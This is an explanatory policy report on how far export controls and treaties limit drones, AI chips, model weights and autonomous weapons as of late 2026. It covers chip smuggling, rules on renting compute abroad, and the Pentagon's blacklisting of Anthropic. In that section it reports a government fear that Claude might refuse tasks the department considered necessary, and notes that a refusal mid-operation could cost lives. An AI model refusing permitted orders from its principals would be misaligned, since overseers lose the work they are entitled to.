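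In September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review requests for large drones the way it reviews those for crewed fighter aircraft, and would no longer presume refusal. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites an official who said the change would put American sellers ahead of Turkish and Chinese competitors. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. President Trump had already loosened the policy in 2020, and the Biden administration had also changed it.

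The regime is voluntary, so no other member could veto the new reading. Critics of the 2020 change warned that other members, which include Russia, could reinterpret the rules in their own favour. More exports also give enemies more chances to capture the drones. Kuramitsu notes that Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that an enemy would obtain the technology. Saudi Arabia borders Yemen, where the Houthis have shot down more than a dozen American Reapers since late 2023.

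### Small drones

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased its export controls on civilian drones in an interim rule in January 2026 and a final rule on 13 August. Before the change, a drone that could fly for more than 30 minutes could need a licence on national security grounds. The limit is now three hours, and exporters can send most drones below it to most countries without a licence (Lester, 2026, *BIS eases US export controls on drones*). Much of the software for these drones, including updates, also needs no licence for most destinations.

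Some limits remain. The law firm Steptoe lists them:

- stricter controls on any drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever it carries;
- licences for drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, so that nobody can buy a cheap drone just to remove the equipment;
- licences for sales to military users in countries such as China and Russia;
- embargoes on particular countries.

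Officials argued that the old limit no longer kept anything secret and that it burdened American companies without stopping anyone from getting a drone. They found that universities openly teach, and open-source communities share, the engineering behind drones that can fly for more than an hour, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026).

Whether they are right depends on how many of the blocked sales foreign companies replace. If American refusals stop 100 drone sales and rivals make 95 of them, the control has kept five drones out of circulation and American companies have lost 100 sales. If rivals make only 40, it has kept out 60. Rivals probably replace nearly all blocked sales of ordinary camera drones, because Chinese companies dominate that market. They replace a smaller share for Reaper-sized aircraft, as the trouble with Chinese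 drones in Jordan and Iraq suggests, so the same argument is weaker for the State Department's change than for the Commerce Department's.

A control can also be useful without stopping a sale, because a licence application leaves a record of the buyer that investigators need when they trace a weapon. Exporters no longer create that record for most short-endurance drones.

The effect on armed groups is likely to be small, because most FPV drones fly for less than 30 minutes and even the old limit did not cover them. American companies also make few of the parts. On the same day as the August rule, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and components, partly because American manufacturers depend on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. Both measures are meant to help American companies sell more drones at home and abroad.

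### Sanctions on drone parts

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned the export to Russia of many electronic parts, including ordinary ones. In 2022, the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found at least 450 kinds of foreign parts in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. The same year, Conflict Armament Research found that American companies had made 82% of the components it documented in Iranian drones used in Ukraine.

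Some of those parts reached Russia or Iran before the bans, but others came later, such as the voltage converter from January 2023 in a drone that Ukraine recovered that April. Wreckage contains only the parts that got through, so it can't show how many the sanctions stopped.

The Kyiv School of Economics estimated from trade records that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Much of the trade had moved to China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the price of the same goods sold elsewhere rose by 9%.

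The sanctions have therefore raised the price of restricted parts more than they have blocked the supply. If a $35,000 drone contains $5,000 of these parts, an 87% rise in their price adds $4,350, or about 12%, to the drone's cost. The $5,000 is an invented figure, but the example shows why a government at war would go on paying. A shortage of one part that has no substitute would do more harm, which is a reason to concentrate controls on a few items.

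Manufacturers have limited means of stopping this trade and little incentive to investigate it. They sell millions of ordinary chips through distributors, and a company that questioned every reseller would have to pay for the checks and would lose orders to its rivals.

### Chips

The United States told Nvidia in August 2022 to stop selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and issued a general rule that October. Nvidia then designed slower versions that were just within the limits. The Commerce Department banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another version to fit the new limits.

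Since then, the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to China's armed forces.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that bans protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and force them to improve, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia has a large financial interest in the question, and Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Supporters of the controls reply that China would develop its own chips in any case and that every American chip sold there adds computing power in the meantime. In June 2025, a senior Commerce Department official estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000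 AI chips that year, though some private analysts thought it could make several times as many. If the official was right, the 880,000 approved chips would equal more than four years of Huawei's production at that rate, and the American chips are faster.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, as reported in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The number of chips approved for legal sale falls within this range.

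Court cases account for a small part of either figure. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. At eight chips per server, that would be about 600 chips, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate. A much larger number may have passed through Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States. The Information estimates that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips, according to Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia has denied wrongdoing, and Megaspeed says it is conducting an internal investigation.

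Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that AI servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. However, one defendant in the Taiwanese case sent a text message asking for a driver with a forklift.

Commercial pressure seems to have weakened Nvidia's own checks. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees work on export compliance. Since 2022, Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. The company says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by summer 2025, but shipping records show that equipment worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed in the following eight months. Nvidia has since promised to hire more compliance staff and to require some foreign data centres to use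 software that reports the location of Nvidia chips.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims to have found traces in published weights showing that four Chinese developers trained models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Other researchers would need to reproduce this finding. Even if correct, it would not prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips in another country.

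### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries, so the controls moved demand abroad without reducing it by the same amount. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor.

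Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. A data centre's refusal to identify its customers counts as a warning sign, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use.

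The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to repeat a notable training run from two years ago, but far fewer than the newest models need. It could apparently rent just under the limit at each of several data centres, provided that the centres did not share work.

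The Commerce Department also says this kind of renting has been illegal since 2023, a claim that surprised many lawyers. Companies are less likely to obey a rule if officials explain what it means only years later.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Both accounts suggest that the controls held DeepSeek back, although they also gave it more reason to develop the methods for saving computing power that it became known for.

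Chinese open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by roughly four to seven months, according to most of the estimates described earlier. This lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because American developers also have more money and experience, while distillation and smuggling shorten the lag. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, and there is no comparable country from which to estimate this.

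Chip controls probably affect how widely a model can run more than whether somebody can train one. A company with too few chips can concentrate them on one large training run, but it then has fewer left to serve customers or operate many agents.

### The rule on closed weights

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first American export control specifically for model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing such weights abroad.

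It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. There is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a better one, but the second exemption meant that the control would cover fewer models each time a developer anywhere released a stronger open-weight model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that it would hold back American innovation and offend dozens of countries placed in a lower tier. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Because the government never enforced the control, there is no evidence of what effect it would have had. It would have stopped more legal transfers than thefts, because spies would not have applied for licences, although the storage conditions could have made some thefts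 harder.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that other countries build on American rather than Chinese technology. Officials have since threatened sanctions over some Chinese models because they say the developers distilled American models without permission, not because the developers published the resulting models.

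Supporters of open weights say universities, small companies and security researchers can study and adapt a model they hold themselves. No supplier can read their data, raise the price or cut them off. Supporters also point out that stopping American developers from releasing weights would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers, who already publish many of the strongest ones.

Opponents answer that developers who find a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day, but can't do either once they have published the weights. DeepSeek's models are popular among ARTEX users, which suggests that attackers look for models without such limits.

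Much of the disagreement is about how much a new model adds to what attackers already have. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The evidence has since changed, because open-weight models can now carry out much longer cyberattacks. Still, an American ban would prevent little harm if a Chinese developer published an equally capable model the next month. This argument, also made about drones, is strongest for models that others can already match and much weaker for a model well ahead of every published one.

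Requiring developers to test models before publishing them would be less drastic than a ban. Dario Amodei supports testing but opposes a ban. His company sells closed models and would lose less from a testing requirement than an open-weight developer would. Testing would delay publication by weeks or months, which could give defenders time to repair flaws, but only for models whose developers obeyed the rule.

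### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on what rules for lethal autonomous weapons might contain. The report describes what counts as such a weapon, affirms that people must exercise control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or whether they are predictable, reliable and explainable.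 Those omissions matter for escape and capture because a rule that covers only a commander's use of a weapon comes too late to affect how its developer built or protected it.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. The members agreed that experts would spend two more years working out an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

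Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". It goes further than the earlier mandate to discuss elements of an agreement, but campaigners called it a delay. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

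Support is much wider outside the consensus system. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These states could write a treaty without the objectors, as governments did with cluster munitions. It would bind only the states that joined, and most of the leading producers would probably stay out, but it might still discourage companies and banks in those states from supporting the weapons.

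Voluntary promises have also lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration, even though it was not binding. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that did not sign, according to Volpi Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

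Rivalry explains much of this. A state that expects its enemy to use autonomous weapons gives up more by renouncing them than it did by renouncing blinding lasers. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could get autonomous weapons that target people, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That argument might appeal to major powers as well.

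### Developers' own terms

AI developers can limit military use in their contracts, but several have relaxed their policies. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use, and in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Licence terms give especially weak protection against military use of open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

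Anthropic refused to allow the US Defense Department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The department reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic.

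OpenAI says its agreement keeps its models out of weapons because they run only in the cloud, and an autonomous weapon needs a model on board. Running only in the cloud limits a model's direct control of a drone in flight, but it doesn't rule out using the model to choose targets or plan missions that simpler software on the drones then carries out.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision under two different laws, with opposite results:

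- **California, 27 August 2026.** Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.
- **Washington, 25 September 2026.** An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law required no bad motive, only a reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

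The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

A model that refuses an order during an operation could lead to deaths, so the government's concern is understandable. But refusals trained into a model are one of the few limits that still work once it runs on a customer's own computers. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems, so it could not switch them off there. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials filed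 a brief supporting Anthropic, warning that developers will avoid building safeguards if the Pentagon can penalise them for any it dislikes.

Competition worked against the restriction here because OpenAI was ready to replace a supplier that refused. Several developers acting together would have more bargaining power, but an agreement among competitors about whom to supply could raise legal problems.

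### How these controls compare with the ones that worked

The table applies the five conditions drawn from past agreements to each item. The entries are judgements about the situation at the end of 2026.

| Item | Few suppliers | Most can do without it | Clear rule | Cheating is detectable | Cheats expect a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large armed drones | Partly | Partly | Less than before | Mostly | Rarely |
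| Small drones and parts | No | No | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | No | Partly: it keeps changing | Partly | Partly |
| Closed model weights | Yes, until a theft | No | No specific export rule | Rarely | Partly |
| Open-weight models | No, once published | No | No US restriction on publishing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | Not yet | Rarely | Untested |

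Chips are the most promising of these to control. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A chip can't be copied like a file, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Finding out who is using the data centre is much harder, which is why the November 2026 rule relies on customer checks. Because buyers want the chips so much, controls will probably make access slower and more expensive, and buyers will constantly try to get around the rules. That result would be closer to the case of A. Q. Khan's customers than to the ban on blinding lasers.

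Closed weights also start with very few holders, but a single theft creates another possible supplier. Good security therefore has to limit their spread, as export controls and inspections do for uranium. After a theft, chip controls can limit how many copies of the model the thief can run.

Small drones meet almost none of the conditions, so governments have more to gain from defending against them and tracing their sellers than from trying to keep the technology scarce. Large drones are easier to count and still have fewer makers, but the main exporters compete for the same customers. An agreement among them would need to include China, and the United States would have to give up the sales it has just made easier.

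Autonomous weapons are hard to control because they often differ from human-controlled ones only in their software, which states have reason to keep from inspectors. A ban on systems that target people, which the Red Cross and many campaigners want, would be clearer than a ban on autonomy in general and would still allow missile defences and other systems that attack only objects. Enforcement would still depend largely on evidence from the battlefield, and investigators have so far struggled to establish what the software did in the disputed case of the Kargu-2 in Libya.
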